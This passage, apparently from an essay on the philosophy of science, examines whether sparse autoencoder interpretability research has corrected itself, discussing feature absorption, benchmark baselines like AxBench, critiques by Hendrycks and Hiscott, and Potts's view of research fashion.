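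Ian Hacking, whose example of the two microscopes supports the use of independent instruments, also argued that laboratory sciences become stable as researchers adjust their theories, apparatus and ways of analysing data to fit one another. The theory then holds for the results that this apparatus produces and this analysis selects. Hacking did not think such results were invented, since the material world often resists adjustment. But a good fit between theory and instrument may partly result from these adjustments.

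Early research on autoencoders was open to this kind of self-vindication. According to the theory, a model's features are directions, and few are active at once. Researchers trained autoencoders to find directions that were seldom active, and the main score was higher when they succeeded. When a feature seemed to have no clear meaning, they could train a larger autoencoder or change the penalty. The discovery of absorption was not circular in this way, because it relied on a fact that no adjustment to an autoencoder can change, the first letter of "short".

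Practical tasks can also show researchers that they are wrong, though researchers can adapt to them too. They can keep changing the features, labels or task until an autoencoder outperforms the baseline, or choose a weak baseline. Smith and colleagues describe the danger as having a hammer and looking for a nail. A success is more convincing if researchers choose the task and baseline before they see the results, as Levine's experiment with random numbers would suggest.

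### Correction or fashion

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott take a harsher view in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They place sparse autoencoders in a series of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, including saliency maps and pictures of what activates individual neurons. They think these methods disappointed because their aim was mistaken. A modern model takes up terabytes, they argue, so an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out most of it, including the unusual cases in which safety failures are likely. They recommend studying patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule.

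Their history is a fair reason to be cautious about the next method. The argument about size is a good reason to doubt that researchers can explain a whole model, but it does not show that they cannot correctly explain one behaviour. Their preferred alternative, representation engineering, also has to beat simple baselines. AxBench included one of its techniques and found that methods for steering through internal representations largely lagged behind prompting and finetuning.

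Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, rejects talk of a crisis. He thinks interpretability researchers worry more about their methods than people in other areas of AI, who carry on despite setbacks. In August 2024 he called the rapid convergence on autoencoders premature because the method had no record of success. He thinks the later loss of interest was just as poorly justified, since the evidence showed only that the method works better for some tasks than others. He also notes that negative results had little influence until prominent supporters of the method began to report them. Collins similarly found that in the dispute over Weber, it mattered who said the waves were not there, as well as what the experiments had found.

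Fashion therefore explains much of how many people worked on autoencoders and when, but not why they learned what they did. Absorption is a specific fault with a known cause, and researchers can reproduce it in a network with four features. The redesign reduced it by a factor of about ten. The audit then identified scores that got worse as training went on. Some of the people who did this work had built the method and its benchmark.

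Chang's standard of self-correction is therefore easy to meet. Researchers first treated sparsity as a sign of a good feature, then used sparse features to study spelling and learned that sparsity was damaging those features. They changed both the instrument and the standard for judging it.

The record on enrichment is weaker. Matryoshka autoencoders are nearly as accurate as older designs and learn more complete general features. But this improvement has led to few uses in which autoencoders clearly beat simpler tools. Autoencoders also show no sign of converging as thermometers did, since the best design depends on the test and a new training run may produce different features.

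In December 2025 a group led by Neel Nanda at DeepMind argued that attempts to reverse-engineer whole models had made too little progress towards their near-term goals, and that researchers should pursue more practical goals. That change could help researchers correct their methods, because practical tasks expose faults that don't show up in reconstruction scores. It could also end the correction early if researchers drop each method as soon as a baseline beats it. Chanin and colleagues learned why the S feature failed only because they kept studying it after the probe had outperformed it.
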